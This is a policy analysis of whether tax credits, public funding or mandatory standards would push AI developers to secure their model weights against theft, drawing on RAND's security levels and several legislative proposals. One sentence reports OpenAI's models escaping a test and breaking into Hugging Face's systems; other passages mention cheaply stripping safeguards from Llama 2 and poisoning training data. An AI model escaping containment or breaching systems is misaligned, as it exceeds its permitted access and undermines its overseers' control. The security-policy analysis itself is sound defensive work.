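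Companies can revise promises of this kind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, commits it to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous, using AI Safety Levels that are separate from RAND's scale. In the first version, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without having defined the fourth in the detail it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did state which abilities would trigger the fourth level. Anthropic was free to change the policy because it was voluntary, and a company that had taken public money in return for meeting a fixed standard would have less freedom to do so.

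In May 2024 RAND listed several measures that developers should adopt first, including giving fewer people access to the weights and setting up programmes to detect disloyal staff. It said none was in wide use but all were feasible within a year. Two and a half years later, two of the richest developers still appear to be around SL3 at best. They may have judged that further protection was not worth the cost to them, or they may have been adding staff and computers faster than they could secure them. A subsidy would help more in the first case.

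### What the protection costs

No developer has published the dollar cost of reaching any of RAND's security levels. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's announcement, which describes the effort in weeks and number of people.

| Kind of cost | Examples | Figures from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Dedicated servers, encryption devices, monitoring systems | None |
| Staff | Security engineers, guards, vetting, escorts | Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects |
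| Facilities | Shielded rooms, isolated data centres | None |
| Lost research speed | Delayed training, slower approval of code, less collaboration | Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks |
| Technology that does not yet exist | Chips that protect weights from their own host computer, reliable screening of training data | None |

Equipment is probably the easiest of these costs to measure, since the developer has an invoice for each purchase. It is probably also a modest part of the total at the higher security levels, where the rules about people and buildings become demanding.

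The staff figure gives only a rough idea of cost. Assuming each of the 100 employees costs Anthropic $1 million a year, the total would be $100 million. But some of them will work on the behaviour of AI models rather than on security, and Anthropic also loses the research they would otherwise have done. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to this work before the latest transfer. At SL5, even simple tasks need more people. To keep two cleared employees in one room around the clock, a company would need at least nine people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or illness.

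Facilities are expensive mainly because a company has to commit to them early. Continuous shielding is hard to add to a finished data centre, so a developer that may need SL5 in 2029 has to pay for some of it before it knows whether it will. This is why Thiergart and colleagues want companies to start now. If the developer never needs SL5, part of the money will have been wasted.

The six-week delay is the most informative figure, although it also gave Anthropic time for work unrelated to theft. According to Mathur, Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. Six weeks is about 12 to 23 percent of that six-to-12-month lead. If stealing a model would erase the whole lead, a six-week delay protects the lead on average only if it lowers the chance of theft by at least about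 12 to 23 percentage points. That is a large reduction for one model, but better security also protects later models.

Pausing can hurt a developer more than it hurts the country, because the developer may lose customers to an American rival that doesn't pause, while the country keeps its lead as long as one of them stays ahead. Rosen said that isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access could slow the development of models. A tax credit for security spending would not cover the lost time, because that time doesn't appear on an invoice.

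Some of the protections SL5 requires are not yet available at any price. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to keep weights secret even from an attacker who controls the host computer or physically has the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and chip makers' security designs generally do not cover physical attacks. Designing new protections into a chip takes years, so a developer has to persuade the manufacturer to add them long before it needs them. Attackers can also hide material in training data that later makes a model misbehave, and nobody can reliably detect this when the attacker is skilled.

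A more secure chip would protect every developer that bought it, so each developer has reason to wait for another to pay for the design. A tax credit for developers' own security spending would do little to change this. Paying chip makers or researchers directly would probably achieve more.

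## Proposals to pay or require AI developers to protect their models

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a March 2025 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give AI developers a 25 percent federal tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. The group wanted Republicans to include the credit in the large tax bill then before Congress. Axios noted that Republicans had virtually no appetite for new rules for the AI industry and would probably be more receptive to an incentive. Governments could also pay for secure facilities directly or require developers to protect their models.

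### A credit for research

To claim the credit, a developer would have to meet three conditions:

- It spends more on this research than it did the year before.
- It publishes its findings, with redactions where security calls for them.
- It maintains a public policy that explains how it assesses risks, secures its systems and responds to incidents.

The credit would end after ten years. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run it, with advice from agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

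Only one of the proposal's eight kinds of qualifying research, protection against adversarial attacks and unauthorised access, clearly covers theft. The others include fairness, data privacy and how people work with AI. A developer could therefore earn the whole credit without making its weights any more secure. The group's examples of underinvestment also concern how models behave. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team studying how to control very capable AI, then disbanded the team within a year. It also reportedly rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model.

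Even a developer that cares mainly about theft would get little from this credit, because most of the protections on RAND's lists are not research. If it spent $100 million on better protection, with $10 million going to research and the rest to guards, staff vetting, monitoring and secure buildings, the credit would pay $2.5 million, or 2.5 percent of the total. The credit would also favour inventing a new protection over buying one that already works.

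There is still a good case for subsidising research that other developers can use, and the publication rule is meant to ensure that they can. Publishing the design of a security system often makes it stronger, because outsiders find its flaws, but publishing a list of the attacks that got past a developer's defences would mainly help attackers. If the developer redacts everything sensitive, though, taxpayers may pay for research that nobody else can use. Developers could instead share sensitive findings privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already lets AI companies exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, according to the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025).

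Requiring a public security policy would change little at the leading companies. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation of the proposal, Haykel acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such policies. The policy would have to describe the developer's security, but the developer would not have to meet any particular level. An audit against RAND's SL3 controls would be a more useful condition.

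Congress passed the tax bill in July 2025 without the credit, and no later bill appears to have taken it up. The AI tax credit in the AI Workforce Training Act, introduced in February 2026, would cover 30 percent of employers' costs for training workers to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee, according to BillTrack50's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026).

### Two readings of the baseline rule

Haykel illustrates the credit with an imaginary developer, Matrix, that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel says Matrix can treat $10 million of its income, equal to a quarter of that spending, as exempt from tax. At the 21 percent tax rate, this would save Matrix only $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of the spending. A true 25 percent credit would save it the full $10 million, and the figures below assume that the group intends a true credit.

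The rule that spending must exceed the previous year's can also be read in two ways. A developer whose spending has risen could get the credit on all its spending or only on the increase. Haykel's example suggests the first reading, since it applies the 25 percent to the whole $40 million. If Matrix spent $39 million last year, it would receive $10 million under the first reading and $250,000 under the second.

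The threshold is expensive because research budgets at a fast-growing developer tend to rise every year, and Matrix would collect $10 million for an increase it might have made anyway. Haykel writes that the rule ensures the credit rewards new investment instead of subsidising existing investment, but with a threshold most of the money would go to existing investment.

A threshold also penalises a developer for acting quickly. Suppose Matrix spent $40 million last year and has $90 million of security research to do over the next two years. If it spends $60 million in the first year and $30 million in the second, it gets $15 million for the first year and nothing for the second. If it spends $44 million and then $46 million, it gets $22.5 million. The government would pay it $7.5 million more for delaying urgent work.

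Under the incremental reading, the credit would cost far less, but its moving base would cut the real value of a 25 percent rate to about 2 percent. A base fixed in dollars would avoid both problems. Haykel suggests one useful addition, making the credit refundable or transferable for developers that are losing money.

*Tax incentives for AI safety*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the simpler idea of letting a developer deduct an additional 50 percent of costs such as a safety researcher's salary. This deduction is worth the same as a 10.5 percent volume credit, so it would also subsidize the salaries of researchers the developer already employs.

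### Rewarding buyers and penalising unsafe developers

Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, of the University of Alabama, proposed a broader scheme in a 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*. TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* lists four parts: rewards for safety research, tax credits for people and businesses that buy safe AI, rising tax penalties for developers that fail to comply, and public research on AI safety funded by those penalties.

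The research rewards have much the same limits as the 25 percent credit, although they would also cover training staff in secure design, according to a review by the tax scholar Doron Narotzki. They are modeled on the US tax credit for developing drugs for rare diseases. Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that drug companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed where they spent additional money. A safety credit might similarly affect which team gets additional engineers or computer chips. The comparison is weaker for security, because a regulator's approval shows that a drug company has produced something, while nobody can count the thefts that a developer prevented.

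Arbel accepts that developers might pass off ordinary work as safety research, but thinks it would be irrational for them to design elaborate schemes for a modest subsidy. However, they wouldn't need an elaborate scheme, because relabelling work already under way costs almost nothing.

The buyers' credit could have a much larger effect. Arbel suggests a discount of, say, 10 percent on AI services that pass a safety certification. If a developer sells $10 billion of services a year to American customers, certification would save those customers $1 billion, and the developer could keep part of that by charging more. Customers have little reason to care whether someone steals the weights, since theft doesn't make the original model work any worse, but a credit tied to protection would give them a reason. It would also affect foreign developers who sell in the United States.

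However, the properties that Arbel suggests certifying, such as resistance to manipulation and safeguards against misuse, do not include protection from theft, so the certifier would have to add it. The credit in this example would also cost the government $1 billion even if the protection cost the developer only $100 million. And it would not reward the developer for protecting a model that it keeps for its own research, which may be the model most worth stealing.

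Under the third part, developers would pay a tax surcharge for preventable risks and repay earlier tax benefits after a serious safety failure. For weight security, a failed audit would again be a better trigger than a theft, because developers could hide a theft.

The published version, *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026), describes three mechanisms instead of four and now proposes funding public research by taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers. This is a milder threat, because a developer that never claimed any benefits has nothing to return. It is also an unreliable source of money, because the penalty would raise very little if it succeeded in deterring unsafe development. But public research funding could pay for things that every developer needs and none wants to fund alone, such as more secure chips.

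According to Narotzki, Eyal and Arbel concede that safety is hard to measure and that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge it. This is less of an obstacle for the narrower task of protecting weights, at least up to SL3, because auditors can now check for the controls on RAND's list.

### Government research and secure facilities

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 plan published by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), Sella Nevo proposes a national effort to make SL5 possible. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work on model weights, wants the US government to pay for much of the missing technology. The aim is to have the tools ready in case the country needs them, without requiring anyone to use them immediately.

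Much of the plan consists of research and testing:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) would help developers find flaws in their software, and the Defense Department's research agency would develop ways to rewrite insecure code.
- Public money would go into chips that resist tampering and leak no useful signals. The government would also share some of its own anti-tampering technology, which it has been reluctant to do.
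- Federal agencies would develop ways to screen staff who have access to sensitive systems.
- Every three months, government hackers would attack strategically important AI systems using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and the developer would have to fix the serious weaknesses quickly.

The largest item is a set of SL5 data centres, which the government would own and run with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. Nevo expects them to cost tens of billions of dollars. Small pilot sites would come first. These could run trained models but not train new ones, and could house a model in an emergency if it was found to be dangerous after training.

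IFP recommended a smaller first step in 2026, in which the government would agree on guidelines for reaching SL4 or SL5 and build a prototype for its own sensitive work. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a larger version. RAND was also highly confident that such a centre could keep weights secret for five years using existing computer hardware, with no research breakthroughs.

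The gap between hundreds of millions and tens of billions of dollars is largely due to the buildings' different purposes. RAND's estimate covers only running finished models, which takes far fewer computers than training a leading one. A government could therefore protect an existing model at moderate cost, but this would not help if a spy had already copied the weights from the company that trained it. The prototype is cheap compared with a broad subsidy. At the upper estimate of $345 million, it would cost as much as a 25 percent credit on $1.38 billion of private spending.

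Public research does not ensure that developers will install the protections it produces. Nevo leaves open whether they would adopt them voluntarily, for a reward or because the law required it. The government could offer a tax credit for adopting the technology once the research is finished, when officials would know much more about what it costs.

### Four ways to promote a common standard

For their RAND report, Mitch and colleagues studied how American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care enforce security standards, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security profession. They then compared four approaches for AI:

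| Approach | Who is covered | Main pressure to comply | Security expected | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | All developers of high-risk models | Fines and suspension | High | High |
| Federal purchasing conditions | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Loss of government business | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that join | Reputation | Medium to low | Low |
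| Voluntary cooperation | Developers that choose to take part | Market forces | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments. Mitch and colleagues could not establish which existing systems produced the best security, because too little data is public.

The mandatory version of the proposal would need an act of Congress and would sort developers by the computing power used to train their models. Developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations would have to protect their models against hostile states and let government hackers test their defences. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the problem continued, up to a limit such as 2 percent of annual revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would reach the $200 million limit in under six weeks. If protection cost more than that, the developer might prefer to pay the fine,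 so the regulator's power to halt training would matter more.

A fixed computing threshold would soon miss some dangerous models. IFP estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today might then take only 10²⁵ next year, which would put its developer in the middle category, with much weaker duties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating the company instead of the model, for instance once its total spending on AI research exceeded a set amount. The rules could then also cover how the company handles research secrets, which aren't specific to any one model.

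The government could introduce purchasing conditions more quickly, since the White House could begin with a policy memorandum. But a developer that earned $200 million a year from federal agencies would give up that business rather than spend $300 million a year to keep it. The conditions would also have to cover the developer's own computers, because agencies can already use some leading models through approved cloud services, and the developers don't have to apply the full government controls where they build the models.

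Industry certification has a mixed record. Card companies made shops follow a security standard without a law requiring it, but some of the scanning tools used to check compliance missed known flaws. Electricity companies did not fully follow their industry's voluntary standards, and in 2005 Congress made the standards enforceable. Government regulators have had trouble too. The legal authority for the government's chemical industry programme expired in 2023, and the number of investigators enforcing health-data rules fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while reports of breaches rose. A tax credit that depends on audits would need similar staff.

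Voluntary cooperation with the government can still provide services that AI companies can't buy. Only the government can check a job applicant against classified records of foreign spies. It could do this by granting formal clearances, which are limited to US citizens, or by telling the company whether an applicant passed. Government hackers can also imitate the methods of particular foreign states. One federal team spent eight months testing a single agency's defences, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. But the office that handles clearances already has a backlog, and companies may hesitate to let government hackers into their networks.

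### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they prevent insiders and outsiders from altering or copying unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but a developer can be fined up to $1 million for not following its own framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model and used it for years.

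New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It requires developers to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires a developer to reach SL3.

European law is stricter. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and the buildings that house them. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, requires signatories to plan for at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. Its measures include keeping a register of every place where the weights are stored, encrypting the weights and checking the backgrounds of people with access. A company must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. Fines under the Act can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company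 with revenue of $20 billion.

The reporting duty has already had some practical effect. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which contrasts this disclosure with doubts about whether American state laws could handle such an event.

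A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would require developers of advanced AI to report security breaches to the government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Senator Bill Hagerty's BLADE Act instead targets those who copy models. It would have the government identify the foreign organisations behind illegal distillation, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026).

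### Combining a credit with a rule

If Congress required SL3 and a developer spent $200 million to comply, a 25 percent credit would cost the government $50 million. If the regulator enforced the rule, the credit would add nothing to the developer's protection, because the developer would have to spend the money anyway. That is why FERC's incentive for electric utilities ends once an investment becomes mandatory.

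The $50 million might still be worth paying if it got a strict rule through Congress. Companies would have less reason to fight a requirement that the government helped to fund, and legislators who worry about competition with China could support it more easily. Medicare similarly paid hospitals to adopt electronic records and later penalised those that hadn't. Congress could reduce the cost by limiting the credit to the first two or three years, or to smaller developers, since Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules favour companies with more resources.

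Arbel also argues for starting with incentives because nobody yet knows exactly what a good safety rule should require, and a credit could help developers work that out. Once several developers had adopted a practice, courts might treat it as the standard of reasonable care, which would put pressure on the rest even without a new law. Arbel's claim that incentives "foreclose nothing" is too optimistic, because a developer that receives $50 million a year for voluntary protection, and will lose it when protection becomes compulsory, has a financial reason to oppose the rule. Congress could weaken that motive by promising to pay early adopters for a fixed number of years, even if protection becomes compulsory in that time.

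The EU's code requires its signatories to plan for insiders and outsiders without state backing, roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. Developers that sell in Europe therefore already have a legal reason to approach SL3, and part of an American credit for reaching it would pay for work they have to do anyway. A credit that began with the additional measures for SL4 would overlap much less with existing law.

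## Testing whether a tax credit would raise AI developers' protection

The argument for giving AI developers a security credit has five premises:

1. The theft of a leading model would harm people outside the company that built it.
2. Developers discount that harm when they decide how well to protect their models.
3. More money would buy more protection.
4. A credit would change what developers spend.
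5. No other tool would do the job better.

A credit is good policy only if all five are at least roughly true. To test them, suppose the theft of a developer's best model would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. Outsiders would bear 90 percent of the total, so the corrective rate would be 90 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, and some of the objections below would change them a good deal.

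### Harm to outsiders

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see what customers do with it. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts of some people who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A thief running a private copy would avoid this monitoring and could also remove the model's safeguards. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish said that his group at the nonprofit Palisade Research had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. He also expected thieves to be less careful than the developers they steal from, since an organisation that steals a model is probably in a hurry to use it.

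Intruders could also alter a model instead of copying it. Nevo gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants a hidden weakness for use in a war. The weakness would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer would have little financial reason to look for it.

The main objection is that powerful models are already free to download. The Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed models at tasks such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. The website Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", meaning someone has removed their safeguards. A criminal who can download one of these need not steal a model unless the stolen one is much better for the purpose. The external harm from a theft is therefore only the damage that people could not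 have done with the best free model.

That difference shrinks with time. Sytsma (2026) explains in the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once a developer has demonstrated an ability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and techniques improve. If the $45 billion of harm would build up evenly over two years, but an equally capable free model appeared after six months, the theft would add only $11.25 billion of harm, and the corrective rate would fall from 90 to 69 percent. The developer's own loss would probably shrink too, because the free model would soon have competed with it anyway.

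A six-month delay can still be worth a lot. Sytsma recommends using such a delay to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs to turn a model into a weapon. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a July letter that open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, after the safeguards on closed models blocked its work. Theft brings defenders no such benefit, because the thief keeps the copy. The harm to outsiders is therefore likely to be large if the stolen model has dangerous abilities that no open-weight model has, and small for most other models.

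### Developers' own reasons to protect their models

Anthropic sold shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If a theft lowered that value by 1.3 percent, the average fall after a data breach in the share-price research described earlier, shareholders would lose about $14 billion. With $45 billion of external harm, the corrective rate would then be 76 percent instead of 90. The risks Anthropic described to investors include state hackers, disloyal insiders and spies who take jobs under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

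But shareholders lose that money only if someone discovers the theft. Ladish says that most attacks by states go undetected, citing leaked records from the US National Security Agency that list targets, most of which never became public. A foreign intelligence service that secretly copied a model for its own use would also take no customers from the developer. So the developer might lose almost nothing from the kind of theft that outsiders have most reason to fear.

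Developers bear some of the harm to others in less direct ways. Anthropic told investors that people harmed by its models could sue it, and that a serious incident at any developer could bring a public backlash and strict regulation for the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The risk of industry-wide backlash and regulation gives each developer only a weak reason to be careful, since its rivals would share the consequences of its carelessness. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people materially affected by its conduct, according to the *Form S-1* (2026) it filed to sell shares. This status allows its directors to spend more on security than profit alone would justify, but doesn't specify how much more.

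Nevo also argues that a developer that invests heavily in security by itself falls behind rivals that don't. In 2025 he pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no specific measures even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Plans can change, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic's recent decision to delay training also shows that a developer will sometimes accept a disadvantage that its rivals do not. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but will slow the development of AI only if the whole industry does.

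Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed in 2024 that companies' own incentives might get them to SL3, and some of them perhaps to SL4, but not to SL5. The latest reports place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is consistent with that guess. Developers discount the harm to others, but this matters much more at the higher levels than at SL3.

### What more money could buy

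Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and then raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares. It can afford any security product on the market, so a credit would have to work by lowering the price of security, not by relieving a shortage of cash.

Money and attention have improved protection somewhat. Anthropic's security team had two people working part time in 2022 and a few dozen people by early 2024. Ladish guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget, and cited RAND's warning that some of the necessary research might take five years.

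The guess about cost is probably out of date. Anthropic's operating costs were about $3.4 billion in 2024, and a third of that is $1.1 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 its costs ran at about $70 billion a year, and a third of that is $23 billion. The company has far more computers to protect now, but a staff-vetting programme or a shielded room doesn't cost twenty times as much because sales have grown. SL5 should therefore take a smaller share of the budget than before, though nobody can say how much smaller.

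The five years of research are a harder problem. A developer can hire more guards this month, but it can't buy a chip that doesn't exist yet or the right to check job applicants against classified records. More money would therefore buy a good deal of protection up to SL3, somewhat less at SL4, and little of what SL5 still lacks.

### What a 25 percent credit would change

Take the firm from the Gordon–Loeb example and make every amount 500 times larger. The chance of a theft is then 0.6/(1 + *z*/0.5), where *z* is security spending in billions of dollars. Ignoring income tax, the developer that would lose $5 billion makes these choices:

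| | Security spending | Chance of theft | Outsiders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | $725m | 24.5% | $11.0bn |
| 25 percent credit | $914m | 21.2% | $9.5bn |
| 90 percent credit (best for society) | $3.37bn | 7.7% | $3.5bn |

A 25 percent credit cuts the chance of theft by about 13 percent, while the best outcome for society would be a 68 percent cut. These percentages don't depend on the size of the losses. With this breach function, a credit at rate *s* multiplies the chance of theft by √(1 − *s*), which is 0.87 at 25 percent and 0.32 at 90 percent.

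The smaller credit is still well worth its cost on these figures. If it applied to all the developer's security spending, it would cost the government $229 million and reduce outsiders' expected loss by about $1.5 billion, though most of the danger would remain. The calculation assumes that every additional dollar makes a theft a little less likely, but at the upper security levels a single remaining gap can cancel the benefit of the rest of the spending.

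### When security slows research

Strict security also slows a developer's work. Suppose each dollar spent on protection causes another $4 of losses through slower research and delayed products. The full cost is then $5, and a 25 percent credit on the dollar spent lowers it by 25 cents, or 5 percent.

The assumed ratio of four to one is plausible. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If delaying its next model by six weeks cut its revenue over those weeks by 5 percent, it would lose about $390 million. That is roughly four times the $100 million a year assumed earlier for the staff it is moving to safety and security work.

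Delay affects the developer's behaviour far more than the credit does. When the cost of delay is included, the developer spends only $48 million on security without a credit, down from $725 million, and the chance of theft is 55 percent. The credit lowers that chance to 53 percent. If the government paid the entire security bill, the full cost, including delay, would fall by only a fifth and the chance of theft by 11 percent. To cover 90 percent of the full cost, the government would have to pay $4.50 for each dollar invoiced, and tax officials would have to rely on the developer's own account of how much research it had lost.

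A rule that binds all the rivals can remove part of this cost. Suppose $3 of the $4 is business lost to faster competitors and the other $1 is lost progress. If every developer has to adopt the same protection at the same time, none falls behind the others, so the $3 disappears and the full cost falls from $5 to $2. At that cost, developers that cared only about their own losses would want enough security to cut the chance of theft by 37 percent, as long as their rivals had to buy it too. A credit can't achieve this, because each developer would still choose alone and would still lose customers to any rival that moved faster.

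The rule works less well if some rivals are abroad. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that tighter regulation in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places grow faster. If a third of the lost business went to foreign companies that the rule didn't cover, the full cost would fall to $3 instead of $2, and the chance of theft that developers would want to accept would fall by 23 percent, which is still much more than the credit would achieve. Better protection would also make it harder for those foreign companies to steal the models.

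Subsidies can even make a race more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt them all. The parameter θ measures how much harder a system is to keep safe as its performance improves. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. If θ is 2 and a developer doubles both amounts, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 29 percent. Under the same square-root assumption, cheaper computing power improves safety among identical developers only if θ is below 1. When only one developer gets a discount in the model, a small discount can reduce safety, while a very large one puts that developer so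 far ahead that it can be careful.

Their subsidy applies to computing power that developers can use for either purpose. A credit for guards and background checks wouldn't have this effect, but a credit for "secure" computers might, because the same machines train new models. Anthropic has $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within 12 months, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. If it could classify 1 percent of that as security spending, a 25 percent volume credit would pay it about $175 million for computers it was going to use anyway.

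A credit has one advantage over penalties. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Han and others, who found that taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but that only the taxes can go too far and hold back useful innovation. A badly written security rule could also hold back useful innovation.

### Tax position and scale

Unless the credit is refundable, some leading developers may owe too little tax to use it. Anthropic had operating losses of $551 million in 2023, $2.98 billion in 2024 and $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Most of the company's net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months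 of 2026 came from a non-cash charge on notes that investors could convert into shares.

These operating losses total nearly $13 billion since the start of 2023. Losses for tax purposes can differ a lot from those in the accounts, but Anthropic probably has large ones to carry forward, and US law lets a company use them to cancel up to 80 percent of a later year's taxable income. If Anthropic had $4 billion of taxable income next year before using these losses, it would owe $168 million in tax on the remaining $800 million. If a security credit had the same limit as the research credit, 75 percent of the tax owed, Anthropic could use up to $126 million of it that year. The developer in the example above would have earned a credit of $229 million.

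OpenAI is further from paying tax. Its operating loss in 2025 was $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to accounts made public by the journalist Ed Zitron and cited in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its losses have since grown, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. If OpenAI had to wait five years to use a 25 percent credit, the credit would be worth about 15.5 percent today, at a discount rate of 10 percent. It would then cut the chance of theft by 8 percent, instead of the 13 percent in the example without delay. Google has large profits and could use the full credit at once. A non-refundable credit would therefore give the weakest incentive to the developers with the largest losses.

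Making the credit refundable solves this, but the government might then send $229 million in cash to a company that already has over $130 billion. That might be acceptable if the money changed the company's decisions. The amount is small beside Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $16.96 billion, but the credit could still have an effect, because a manager choosing between two ways to protect a server should care that one costs 25 percent less. However, the chief executive decides whether to delay a model or isolate a data centre, and has much larger sums to consider.

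Fast growth also makes it hard to limit a credit to spending that developers would not have made anyway. Anthropic's workforce grew by about 170 percent in the year to September. Suppose a developer with the same growth spent $100 million on security last year and increases that in line with its staff. It now spends $270 million, and a 25 percent credit on spending above last year's level pays it $42.5 million, even though it spends no more per employee than before.

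### Which security levels a credit could help to reach

| Level | Would developers get there anyway? | What is missing | Could a credit help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 at leading developers | Probably | A deadline | Very little |
| SL3 at smaller developers and suppliers | Often not | Money and skilled staff | Yes, if refundable and paid after an audit |
| SL4 | Perhaps a few | Time, and knowledge of how state hackers work | Somewhat, alongside a common rule |
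| SL5 | No | New technology, vetting and secure buildings | Hardly, until the technology exists |

The leading developers have the cash to reach SL3 and strong reasons to do so, so a credit would mostly pay them for work they were going to do anyway. If they are slow because they are growing faster than they can improve their security, a legal deadline would push them harder than a credit.

Suppliers are a better target for the credit, because a developer with excellent security may still depend on dozens of firms that hackers can break into. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers obtained plans for the F-35 fighter, whose designs had cost more than $50 billion. They broke into some of the less secure companies working on the aircraft and used that access to reach others. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$ stole information about Nvidia's graphics cards and the login details of 71,000 employees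 by deceiving people instead of using advanced hacking tools. The same group broke into Okta, which manages logins for other companies.

A modest credit can change such a firm's decision. Suppose SL3 would cost a supplier $4 million and bring it $3.2 million in avoided losses and new contracts. The supplier would decline, but a 25 percent credit would cut the cost to $3 million and make SL3 worthwhile. The firm would need to secure only the systems through which someone could reach a developer's weights, so the audit should cover only those. If a developer is the supplier's one large customer, it can demand the protection in its contract, and with $5 billion at stake it has good reason to. The credit is more useful for a supplier with many customers, because each would like another to pay for the protection.

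A credit for small developers should go only to those whose models can do something dangerous that freely downloadable models can't. Many small developers make models no better than those anyone can download, and the theft of such a model does outsiders little harm. For eligible developers short of cash, a grant would again be the better choice.

To reach SL4, companies would need to know more about how state hackers work. Nevo wants intelligence agencies to send developers regular and, when necessary, urgent reports on threats to their systems, and to speed up security clearances so that key staff can read the reports. Screening employees properly may require changes to employment law, for which he sees a precedent in the nuclear industry. A credit could pay for some of the equipment and staff that SL4 adds, but most of the burden may be lost time. The credit would work best after a rule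 or an agreement had got the main rivals to move to SL4 together.

Nevo says no existing building or security plan could protect a leading AI system at SL5, against the most capable states, while letting its owner make full use of it. He thinks a suitable data centre is unlikely without government support. He also wants officials to trace where the parts in AI hardware come from, and thinks some employees may eventually need personal protection. A company can't buy most of this from a supplier, so a tax credit would help little. Direct public spending is the better tool, though the government's security record is mixed. Chinese hackers took 22 million personnel records from it, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts and relationships, so a government data centre would need the same hostile testing as a private one.

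### Research secrets

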